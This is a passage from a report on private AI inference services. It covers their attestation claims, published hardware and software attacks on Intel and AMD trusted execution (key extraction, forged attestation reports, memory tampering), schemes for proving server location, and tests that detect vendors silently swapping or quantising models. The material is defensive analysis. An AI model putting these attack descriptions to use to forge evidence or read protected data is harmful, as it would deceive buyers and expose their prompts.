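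Chutes is unusually frank about the limits of its evidence. Its *Make privacy claims from live evidence* tells developers to describe a model as attested only after they have run Intel's verification process and confirmed that it succeeded, not merely because the evidence has the right format. On 8 November 2026, 10 of the 18 models in Chutes' catalogue had names ending in "TEE", but Chutes tells customers to ignore the name and check a separate catalogue field. Agar's *Private AI inference*, also from Chutes, describes end-to-end encryption as an option for eligible workloads, so not every customer gets it.

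In May, the registry complained that the Chutes evidence available through RedPill lacked a GPU check and a configuration hash. Chutes has said it was "building toward" public access to its processor and GPU evidence, along with a full list of its running software. RedPill is less cautious, telling customers that its attestation proves the exact model version and the integrity of the code, without making an exception for models hosted by others.

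Maple, Privatemode and Confer also sell private AI services, but outsiders appear to have published much less about them. In a testimonial on Tinfoil's *Encrypted Cloud Compute*, Maple says that it runs some of its models on Tinfoil's machines. Tinfoil's Stage 1 verdict is relevant to those models but doesn't cover Maple's own software. Privatemode's developer, Edgeless Systems, fixed the disk-encryption flaw in a different product, Constellation, which was one of the eight affected.

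These connections make it hard to judge a vendor by its name. Venice's security depends on whether NEAR AI or Phala hosts the chosen model, and RedPill sells models from Phala, NEAR AI and Chutes. A buyer who picks a different model from a menu could move from a Stage 1 host to a Stage 0 host without noticing.

### What outsiders could find

Any AI company can give its administrators remote access to the servers that handle prompts. Most probably do, since someone has to maintain the machines, and customers have no way to find out. Miller and Bednar could identify this risk at Phala because attestation had committed the company to a particular startup script. Attestation also let them see where the evidence ended, as on the GPU machine behind Venice.

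Finding these gaps still required people who could read a startup script and recognise a development image. A typical customer would have seen a genuine Intel signature and a matching hash. Publishing the problem did not get it fixed quickly. Miller reported the login option on Phala's RedPill models in May, and Bednar found a similar option on Phala's gateway in August. The attestation could not show in either case whether anybody had logged in.

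## Attacks by whoever controls the server

Miller and Bednar could find out what Phala's machines had loaded because the Intel processors in them reported it accurately. Researchers have repeatedly made Intel and AMD processors sign false reports or expose memory they were supposed to protect. These attacks require control of the server. An outside hacker would have to break in to get it, but a hosting company or a vendor that owns its machines already has it.

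### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD designed TDX and SEV-SNP to protect a virtual machine even from a malicious hypervisor. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) asks readers to treat each description of the technology as a goal, not a guarantee. Slides that Singh presented for AMD list what SEV-SNP does not protect against. The host can still deny a virtual machine resources, and it may learn something through certain side channels, which are indirect clues such as a program's pattern of memory use. SEV-SNP also does not resist "advanced physical attacks" on the voltage or data connections of a running server.

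The side-channel exclusion makes the buyer depend on the vendor's programmers. Researchers built a tool that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD then classed the techniques as known and out of scope for its own products too. AMD recommended that developers write code whose behaviour doesn't vary with the secrets it handles. Only someone who reads the vendor's code can tell whether its programmers followed that advice.

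The exclusion of physical attacks is more serious for a buyer who distrusts the host. Intel has the same policy as AMD. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) found that Nvidia does too, and that none of the three companies states the exclusion prominently. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves" (a kind of TEE) "are supposed to secure against". That is a fair criticism of how companies sell these products. A TEE that keeps out a host's administrators but not its technicians is still useful, but many buyers probably don't know about this limit.

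### Attacks that need physical access

Encrypting a whole server's memory at full speed requires compromises. The same data stored in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who taps the connection between processor and memory can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't check whether the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version.

Such attacks can be very cheap. BadRAM, an early example, needed less than $10 of equipment to fake AMD's attestation reports, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. Two more attacks followed in autumn 2025 against servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap recovered data from Intel's SGX by recognising repeated ciphertext. Battering RAM used a $50 device to interfere with the memory instead of only watching it, and affected both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

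Battering RAM's discoverers told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot fix it. Intel said that a memory-encryption feature in some of its Xeon server processors could provide extra protection, and urged customers to secure their machines physically. AMD said in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) bulletin that the attack was outside its threat model and that it planned no fix.

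At first, a buyer could avoid both attacks by choosing a vendor with newer servers, which use DDR5 memory. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, which showed that servers with DDR5 could be attacked too. Earlier work had estimated that equipment for watching a server's memory cost around $170,000. *TEE.fail* did it for less than $1,000. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, but Schneier says the attack itself takes three minutes.

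The researchers extracted attestation keys, which processors use to sign their reports. Some keys came from fully updated machines that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, did not prevent the attack because the researchers monitored the memory connection directly.

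The stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. The buyer relies on measured software on the main processor to collect the GPU's report. Someone who can forge the processor's report can claim that this software is running when it isn't. The buyer could then receive valid evidence about a protected GPU while an unprotected one processes the prompt. The researchers showed that they could run AI workloads this way without any TEE protection.

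The researchers reported the attack to Intel in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. All three acknowledged the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement said the company still considered such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix.

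DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, is cheaper and more capable. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159, excluding labour and development. The device stops some new data from reaching memory, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. An attacker needs brief physical access once to install the device and does everything else through software.

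On Intel TDX, the team switched on a debugging feature that is normally off and used it to read the memory of another customer's virtual machine. It then restored the original settings, so the victim's attestation status looked unchanged. The team also gave its own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's software then produced a valid attestation report for that machine, which could have contained any back door.

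TDX has an optional, stronger integrity mode that would stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's machine in this way, but not from forging the measurement of their own machine. A dishonest vendor that owns the server can supply both the machine and the false measurement, so this mode gives the vendor's buyers little protection.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that the team considered DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks had only read its data. DDRop also affects SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, but the team demonstrated the forged reports on TDX.

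AMD has sometimes released fixes for physical attacks despite its policy. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes an attack that might have let someone run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD called it out of scope but released updates as an extra layer of defence. It could do this because the flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace, whereas TEE.fail exploits how the hardware encrypts memory.

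### Attacks through software alone

AMD and Intel do promise to resist a host that attacks only through software. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection was CacheWarp, in 2023. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler, a later attack that affected both AMD and Intel. In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* showed that a host could read and change protected memory, and forge attestation values, on AMD servers.

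Four similar attacks followed in 2026, all from ETH Zurich. The security processor that signs AMD's attestation reports also sets up SEV-SNP's protections when the server starts. Each attack interferes with communication between this processor and the rest of the server, so the processor works from false information or its instructions never take effect.

Fabricked, an attack made public in April, gives the host full access to a protected machine's memory and lets it forge attestation reports (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), published by the same research group in May, describes another way to forge reports and turn on debugging in a customer's machine. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), published in June, describes an attack that lets a host read and change the memory of a virtual machine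 that has already passed attestation.

The researchers and AMD disagree about how practical Staleus is. XCA reports a 100% success rate. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that an attack depends on precise timing, and rates the flaw's severity at 4.0 out of 10. The timing requirement gives a buyer only limited protection, because a host with unlimited access to its own server can keep trying until the timing is right.

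The fourth attack, Mior, became public in November. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a host can read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested a single Zen 5 processor, from AMD's newest affected generation, and consider the two previous generations potentially vulnerable. They argue that the attack is realistic despite requiring BIOS control, because AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

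Skyfall, a side-channel attack from ETH Zurich and Google that reads data left behind inside the processor, appeared the same week. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine that they had modified to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker could use another technique to cause the pause. *SKYFALL* explains that the attack exposes a machine's secrets, but according to The Hacker News, only Mior also allows a host to change memory and fake reports.

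Reading memory breaks claims 1 and 2, that nobody reads the buyer's data and the vendor doesn't keep it. Even if the buyer's client approved the right program before sending it a prompt, the host could copy the prompt from memory. Forging reports breaks claim 3 as well, because the host could run any program and any model while showing the buyer the measurement of the approved ones.

The table covers the main attacks of 2025 and 2026. "Software control" means control of the hypervisor or operating system, and sometimes also the BIOS.

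| Attack | Access and equipment cost | What researchers obtained | Products affected | Manufacturers' response | Fixes by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Protected data | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Out of scope | None known |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical and software control; $50 | Access to protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Out of scope | Updates cannot fix it |
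| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical and software control; under $1,000 | Attestation keys | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; Nvidia's GPU attestation as a result | Out of scope for Intel and AMD | None known |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and software control; $159 | Protected memory and forged reports on TDX | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical attacks already excluded | None known |
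| Fabricked (2026) | Software control | Protected memory and forged reports | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD issued fixes | Available since late 2025 |
| BreakFAST (2026) | Software control | Debug access and forged reports | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 4 and 5 | In scope | AMD's May bulletin recommends updates |
| Staleus (2026) | Software control | Protected memory | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 4 and 5 | In scope | Available since late 2025 |
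| Mior (2026) | Software control, including the BIOS | Protected memory and forged reports | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and 4 | AMD issued a first fix | Security firmware since August; platform firmware due in December |
| Skyfall (2026) | Software control | Secrets, read only | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD issued a first fix | Microcode since August; platform firmware due in November |

Most of the software attacks target AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel is safer. *Fabricked* (2026) explains that both companies' chips check whether their internal connections are set up correctly, but the researchers could not analyse Intel's checks because Intel doesn't document them. Staleus cannot work on Intel's TDX because TDX has no equivalent of AMD's security processor. XCA leaves open whether attacks like BreakFAST might work on TDX.

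### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a broken machine

In Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior and DDRop, the signing key stays in the chip, and the attacker tricks the system into signing a false measurement. To keep forging reports, the attacker has to keep that server running and compromised. The attacks do not affect customers of other servers.

TEE.fail copies the attestation key. Anyone who has it can sign a report for any software on any computer, even one without a TEE. A dishonest vendor could extract a key from one server, run its entire service on cheaper unprotected machines, and show every customer the reports they expect. The key would not let the vendor decrypt prompts that customers had already sent to genuine servers, because attestation keys only sign reports.

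A key stolen from one owner's chip can also harm honest vendors. If a client accepts a report from any genuine Intel or AMD processor, the key can help an attacker impersonate another company's server, though the attacker would still need to divert the connection and get past any other identity checks. Before TEE.fail, Trail of Bits had warned Meta about this after finding that nothing tied WhatsApp's attestation evidence to processors Meta owned. A list of approved chips reduces the risk for customers of a trustworthy host, but it doesn't help if the key was stolen from the vendor's own chip, which would be on the list.

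Researchers demonstrated forged TDX reports on BuilderNet, a working network that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil TEE.Fail, a Low-Cost DDR5 Bus Attack*. This suggests that a deployed service's ordinary checks would not have caught the forgeries.

### Patch levels and revocation

An attestation report includes the patch level of the processor's firmware, so the buyer's client can refuse a server that lacks a fix. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum patch level to require for each line of processors. Because AMD's signing keys depend on the firmware version, an unpatched server should not be able to sign as a patched one. A key stolen from the old firmware should stop working once clients require the new version, unless the thief also obtained the secrets the chip derives its keys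 from.

Setting the right minimum can be complicated. For the physical attack that AMD chose to fix, a separate marker in the attestation report shows whether the update is present. On one line of processors, AMD didn't change the relevant version number, so a client that compared only version numbers could have failed to detect whether the update was present. In September, AMD (2026) also removed some attestation patch-level values from the bulletin that covers BreakFAST. A small vendor or buyer that had copied those values into its client would have had to notice the revision.

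Requiring up-to-date patches does not stop TEE.fail, because the attack works on fully updated machines. The remaining defence is revocation, in which the chip maker declares that it no longer vouches for a particular key and clients reject reports signed with it. But the chip maker has to know which key was stolen, and although researchers will report the keys they extract, a vendor using a stolen key to deceive its customers will not. Intel or AMD could instead withdraw trust from every chip with the same weakness, but that would shut down honest services on nearly all current server hardware.

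### How long vulnerable machines stay trusted

Even when a fix is possible, a vulnerable server can pass attestation for months. The researchers told AMD about BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and published it seven and a half months later, on 12 May 2026. AMD gave server makers fixes for Fabricked and Staleus between 26 November and 15 December 2025, but didn't publish its bulletin on Fabricked until April 2026 or the one on Staleus until June. For four to six months, buyers had no public notice that these two flaws were a reason to reject older firmware.

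AMD sends updates to server makers, who turn them into BIOS updates for each model, and hosts then have to install them. Publishing the flaw earlier would tell attackers about it before most hosts could fix it, so the delay is reasonable. But secrecy doesn't protect buyers from a host that has found the flaw itself.

The problem can also continue after publication, because buyers' clients may still accept old firmware, as Cohere's and OpenPcc's do on Intel hardware. If clients reject old firmware, the service stops whenever the host is slow to install an update.

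AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes StackWarp, a flaw that the system handled better. Researchers at the German security institute CISPA used it to recover a private key and take control of a protected machine from inside. AMD had released fixes during 2025, and the bulletin gives the patch level that a client can require.

More than a year after researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, no fix is known for any of them.

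### No known use outside research

There is no publicly known case of a host or criminal using one of these attacks against a real customer. Particle.news found no reported use of TEE.fail when the attack became public. SecurityWeek thought StackWarp was unlikely to be used outside research, and named a cloud provider's rogue employees and sophisticated intruders as the most likely attackers.

This is only mildly reassuring, since a victim would have little chance of noticing an attack. DDRop restored the data it had changed, and a forged report passes the same checks as an honest one. Attackers also have easier options. The intruder at NEAR AI needed only a flaw in the program that ran its models, and Phala's operator could have used an ordinary login key. An attacker who could use either route would have no reason to tamper with a server's memory. If vendors close those routes, hardware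 attacks will become more attractive.

### When the vendor owns the server

Data centre guards, cameras and locked racks are usually cited as the defence against physical attacks. How much they help a buyer depends on whether they keep the vendor from physically accessing the server.

If a small vendor rents confidential virtual machines from a large cloud company, the vendor's staff cannot touch the servers and don't control the hypervisor or the BIOS. They would need an accomplice at the cloud company to use any attack in the table. The cloud company could mount the attacks itself, but it would risk the business of all its customers to read the prompts of one start-up's users. In effect, the buyer relies on the cloud company's reputation instead of the vendor's, and the cloud company's is worth far more.

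Some risk remains from rogue technicians and contractors, devices planted in a server during transit, and governments that compel access, all of which De Meulemeester and colleagues mention. A law firm or defence contractor might take these threats seriously. For most buyers who mainly worry that an unknown vendor will misuse their data, an independent cloud is good protection against physical attacks.

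A vendor that rents a whole physical server still can't enter the building, so it can't carry out the physical attacks. But it may control the hypervisor, which is all that BreakFAST and Staleus require. Its buyers therefore depend much more on strict patch levels.

Physical security doesn't protect buyers from a vendor that owns the server. The building may not be guarded, and if it is, the guards will let the vendor's staff in. The vendor can install a device, change the BIOS and run any hypervisor, and nobody else has a reason to stop it.

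The expense is unlikely to deter a small vendor either. In the earlier example, the vendor could sell its customers' data for $100,000. If it spent $159 on parts for DDRop and paid an engineer $30,000 to get the attack working, it would still gain almost $70,000, and the chance of being caught might be as low as 1%. By the honesty condition, it has only $8,000 at stake, so it would profit from cheating.

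Attestation still makes some difference in this case. Without it, a vendor can read prompts by opening a log file, and its employees might do so out of curiosity. With attestation, sound software and up-to-date firmware, the vendor would have to plan a hardware attack and find someone able to carry it out. That person could later report the attack, and the vendor would have trouble explaining a device hidden in its server as an accident. Attestation therefore protects buyers from carelessness and idle snooping, but they still need a reason to trust that the vendor won't commit fraud.

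A buyer therefore needs to know who owns the server and who can reach it. An ordinary attestation report shows neither, so a vendor could say its service runs in a large cloud while sending some prompts to a machine in its own office. To rule this out, the buyer needs separate evidence of the server's location.

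## Proving where the server stands and who can touch it

Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so customers can check its measurement. Anyone with a suitable Intel server can download that firmware and run it at home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, pointed out that the resulting attestation report would look exactly like one from a Google data centre.

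An attestation report identifies the server's processor, its patch level and the software it loaded, but not the building the server is in or who owns it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud* that an AI vendor knows where its service runs, but its customers cannot confirm the location, even if the vendor uses a reputable cloud.

A company that rents a server directly from Google knows whose machine it is using. A small vendor's customers have a contract only with the vendor, which may rent from a reseller that rents from somebody else, or keep the servers in its own office. If the servers are in its office, the vendor has the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop require.

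Some cloud companies already sign evidence that a machine is theirs. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPMs on Azure. Amazon signs the reports from its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so customers have to trust Amazon completely. According to the same post, OVH and OpenMetal, hosting companies that rent out whole servers, offered nothing similar. Four newer schemes try to fill the gap:

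| Scheme | What the buyer learns | Who must be honest, besides the chip maker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's provenance check | The processor is in Google's cloud, in a named region | Google | In use, for Intel TDX on Google Cloud only |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | A named company owned the machine when the endorsement was signed | Whoever signs the endorsement | Tools available, but no known use by a cloud company |
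| Proof of Cloud alliance's list | Alliance members inspected the machine in a data centre | The members and the data centre | In use on a small scale |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The machine has a security chip that the cloud company certified | The cloud company | Prototype |

### Google's register of its own machines

The certificate that accompanies an Intel TDX report contains a number unique to the server. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public register of these numbers for Google's own machines, so a server in the vendor's office would have no entry. The buyer's software looks up the number and, if it finds an entry, retrieves the server's region and the date Google last issued the server's attestation certificates.

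Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's ID into the report. This ties the report to one virtual machine, so nobody can pass off a report from another. Google's tool reads these details from inside the virtual machine, so a buyer checking from outside would have to get them from the vendor.

Flashbots added the register lookup to its attestation software in 2026. It chose Google's method because that was ready to use, though it would have preferred one that any hosting company could adopt.

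A buyer who relies on this check trusts Google's firmware and host software as well as the security of its building. When the Ritual employee reviewed Google's service, before the register was available, Google had not released the firmware's source code. Google's host software also supplied tables describing the machine's hardware, and customers had no signed reference values to compare them with. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in WhatsApp's system that could have given a malicious host access to protected memory. The register would not reveal such an attack, because the machine would still be Google's.

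### Intel's endorsements

Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) would let any hosting company vouch for its machines in a standard format. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains how it works:

1. The hosting company records the permanent ID of each processor it acquires.
2. Each server generates a second ID when it first starts. A factory reset replaces this ID.
3. Intel signs a document linking the second ID to the processors in the server.
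4. The hosting company signs an endorsement saying that the server with that ID belongs to it.
5. The server's attestation evidence includes the same ID, so the buyer's software can match the evidence to the endorsement.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July, sets out the format for these endorsements. Intel does not sign them, and under the draft, buyers decide whose signatures to accept. A vendor could truthfully endorse the servers in its own office, and the buyer would learn only that the vendor owns them. The buyer's software therefore needs a list of acceptable owners.

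The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. A hosting company is supposed to reset a server before selling it, which changes the ID and makes the old endorsement useless. If the company forgets, or someone steals the server, the endorsement keeps working until it expires.

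A reset also helps against stolen attestation keys. If someone extracted a key before the server reached the data centre, reports forged under the old ID would not match an endorsement issued after the reset.

The first release of Intel's tool only extracted IDs, according to Benny_Intel's announcement on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. By July, the tool could also create and sign endorsements. Buyers still have to obtain these separately from the attestation report. Intel has described a later version that would include them in the report, and the Ritual employee expected hosting companies to wait for it instead of building a system they would soon discard.

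### The Proof of Cloud alliance

The Proof of Cloud alliance keeps a list of approved machines for cases where the hosting company can't or won't sign anything. Its members, mostly blockchain and confidential-computing companies such as Secret Network and Phala, inspect each machine and record its hardware ID. zkVerify (2025), another member, says that several members must check and sign each entry, so no company can add a machine by itself.

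The alliance held its first inspection ceremony during the Ethereum conference Devconnect in 2025 and approved five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Members sent the machines random challenges, checked the Intel reports as they arrived and compared hashes of the results.

Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* describes how a buyer uses the list. The buyer's software submits an attestation report to the alliance's server, which verifies it, extracts the hardware ID and looks for it on the list. If the machine is approved, the server returns a signed token. A separate list of revoked machines overrides the approvals. The alliance builds both lists into each release of the server software, so a server running an old release would lack recent revocations. The token does not show that the machine runs acceptable software, so the buyer still has to check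 the measurements.

An approved list cannot show that nobody has ever tampered with a machine. Someone could have extracted its attestation key before the inspection, and the alliance's server would accept reports forged with that key because they would carry the approved hardware ID. Someone could also attach a device after the inspectors leave, and DDRop needs only one brief visit.

The alliance has partial answers to this objection. zkVerify argues that an attacker would have to defeat both the hardware and the building's security. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* emphasises that approved facilities have guards and biometric locks. These precautions make later tampering harder, but they don't help if someone stole a key before the machine arrived. Requiring several signatures protects buyers from one dishonest member, but not from tampering that all the inspectors missed.

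The alliance also plans two stronger levels of checking, one that would add cryptographic evidence from the machine's security chip and one that would monitor machines continuously. Neither was in operation when the Ritual employee reviewed the project in the first half of 2026. The public also could not search the list then, although zkVerify had described it as open to inspection.

Phala's role creates a conflict of interest. Phala rents servers from hosting companies of the kind the alliance inspects, and it sells AI services that look more trustworthy if those servers are on the list. One of Proof of Cloud's tools also uses Phala's service to verify Intel reports. Bednar's audit of Venice gave some reason to worry about Phala's hosting, and a buyer with that worry should want approvals from members with no stake in the machine.

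### A second report from the data centre

Rezabek and colleagues developed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the chip maker's attestation report with a report from a trusted platform module (TPM). The TPM's certificate traces back to the cloud company, so the buyer gets evidence from two independent roots of trust. Miller, whose registry tests AI vendors, is one of DCEA's developers.

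If the vendor rents a confidential virtual machine, the cloud company runs a virtual TPM for it. The virtual TPM and the Intel processor both measure the software that the virtual machine loads as it starts. The buyer's software, or a program inside the virtual machine, compares the two sets of measurements, and a mismatch suggests that they came from different machines.

A vendor that rents a whole physical server controls the hypervisor and could tamper with a virtual TPM. For these servers, DCEA uses the physical TPM:

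1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the firmware, the host's operating system and the virtual TPM software, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The TPM locks a signing key so that it works only if those measurements match an approved version.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its Intel attestation report.
4. The buyer sends a nonce and receives both reports. The buyer's software checks that the key, nonce and measurements agree and that the certificates trace back to Intel and the cloud company.

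The main threat is what Rezabek and colleagues call a "mix-and-match" attack. A dishonest vendor runs the confidential virtual machine in its office and forwards the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server, hoping the buyer will accept the two reports as a pair. DCEA defends against this by putting the hash of the TPM's key in the Intel report. The key on the genuine server also stops working if the vendor replaces the approved host software with its own. Flashbots adds that a buyer can limit the server's response time, because forwarding requests over a long distance takes time.

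Rezabek and colleagues proved that the design resists these attacks even if the host's software is malicious. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware before or after it reaches the data centre, which the cloud company has to ensure.

The prototype runs on Intel servers in Google Cloud. DCEA does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, because SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine only at launch and DCEA compares measurements taken later. DCEA also requires cloud companies to give customers access to the TPM and support a measured start-up. Flashbots warns that the companies may be reluctant, because this complicates their operations and may expose internal details.

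### What each scheme leaves out

*Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach for the 2026 SysTEX workshop on trusted execution, compares POE with DCEA and concludes that neither is sufficient alone. POE identifies a machine's owner but not the software that runs beneath the confidential virtual machine, so someone could run a modified hypervisor on a properly endorsed server and learn secrets through side channels. DCEA can detect an unapproved hypervisor but is harder to deploy.

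Both researchers work with Flashbots, which developed DCEA, so they had an interest in finding POE incomplete. But they acknowledge that POE may be enough in an ordinary cloud, where one company owns and manages the servers or where contracts bind the companies involved. A small AI vendor that rents confidential virtual machines from Google or Microsoft fits that description. Its customers could learn from an endorsement that the cloud company owns the server, which should keep the vendor away from the hardware. They would still have to take the vendor's word that it rents only a virtual machine and not the whole server, because the endorsement doesn't show who controls the hypervisor.

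DCEA would help most when the vendor rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor. The buyer could then reject a hypervisor that nobody had reviewed. However, most of the recent attacks that need only software control target AMD, where DCEA isn't available.

Both schemes also depend on the cloud company's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest data-centre operator who removes an endorsed machine without resetting it. The machine could continue to pass the checks from anywhere until its endorsement expired or the cloud company updated its records. The risk grows when several companies share the work, because the buyer has to trust each company's records and staff. For example, separate companies may build the servers, run the building and manage the software, while a reseller deals with the vendor.

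### Borrowing the host's reputation

A reader of the Ritual employee's post asked whether its real conclusion was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The employee replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has the physical machine, and that the large cloud companies keep their machines away from attackers. The employee acknowledged that relying on them concentrates trust in a few companies, and that a government could still compel one of them to cooperate.

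That reply is sound, but it still leaves the buyer dependent on reputation, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, is quoted in the Ritual post as saying that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Klein and Leffler's theory of why firms stay honest rests on the same reasoning, except that here the firm with something to lose is the host, not the vendor.

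The cloud company only has to keep the vendor's staff away from the servers, as it would for any customer. Unlike an investor or auditor who lends a vendor credibility, it doesn't need to know whether the vendor is honest. If the hardware and software work as intended, the cloud company's administrators can't read the prompts either, so the buyer relies on the company mainly for physical security and accurate records.

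How much reputation a vendor can borrow depends on who hosts its servers. A vendor on Google Cloud can already show its customers that it runs on Google's Intel machines. A vendor that rents from a smaller hosting company may have to rely on the alliance's list, and that company has less to lose than Google.

A vendor that keeps servers in its own building can't rely on a hosting company's reputation. Renting space in a shared data centre would help only if the operator kept the vendor's staff away from the machines and was willing to vouch for that. Otherwise, even if the vendor could prove exactly where its server stands, the proof would only show the buyer that the vendor has physical access to it.

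## Checking which model produced the answer

A buyer who knows where a server is and who has physical access to it may still not know which model it runs. A vendor can save money by swapping in a smaller model or by quantising the advertised one, which means storing its weights less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. A quantised model needs less memory and often answers almost as well, so a vendor may see little reason to mention the change.

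In May 2026, NEAR AI's service used a Qwen model to answer a request for DeepSeek. The buyer's software detected the substitution only because the service reported the Qwen name. Verifiable inference covers methods that check whether an answer came from the stated model and input, and most of them would work even if the vendor reported a false name.

### How often hosted models differ from the label

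*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, offered by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity failed most often. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model, did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection and said they had shown no company the results before publication.

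A company can fail the test without having swapped the model, because quantisation, a hidden watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can also change the answers. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed such changes. Several of the others were well known, so a good reputation did not ensure that buyers got exactly the advertised model.

Unknown sellers seem to do worse. "Shadow APIs" resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 academic papers had used results from 17 of these services. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

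The team tested three of the services in detail. Of the 24 models they offered, 11 failed an identity check and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks are probabilistic and do not establish intent, and that the other 14 services may differ. Resellers that break the developers' terms are also probably less honest than the typical small vendor, but they closely resemble the fly-by-night firms in Shapiro's model of reputation.

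Honest vendors also have reason to want these checks, because some differences are honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some matched only 61–72% of a reference version's behaviour when calling other software. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it.

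### Tests that use only the answers

A buyer can send any vendor some prompts and compare the answers with those from a copy of the model known to be genuine. The vendor doesn't have to agree to the test or supply anything beyond its normal service. The genuine copy can be the developer's own service or, for an openly available model, the published weights run on a rented GPU.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two honest copies give different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues therefore compared groups of answers. In their main test they used 25 prompts, collected an average of ten answers to each from both sources, and scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they matched. They then calculated:

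average similarity within the genuine group + average similarity within the vendor's group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The result is close to zero if both groups came from the same model. The tester can check whether a larger value could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the groups many times and recalculating each time.

In simulations that allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. It always detected a swap between two different models, except within the Llama family, where it missed some swaps about a quarter of the time. Testing a hosted model on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

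Mild quantisation is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried the same test on 8-bit versions of Llama models. On smaller models, the test caught the change less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but failed on those too when the quantised version answered only a fifth of the requests. Gao's median was higher partly because it also covered 4-bit quantisation and watermarks.

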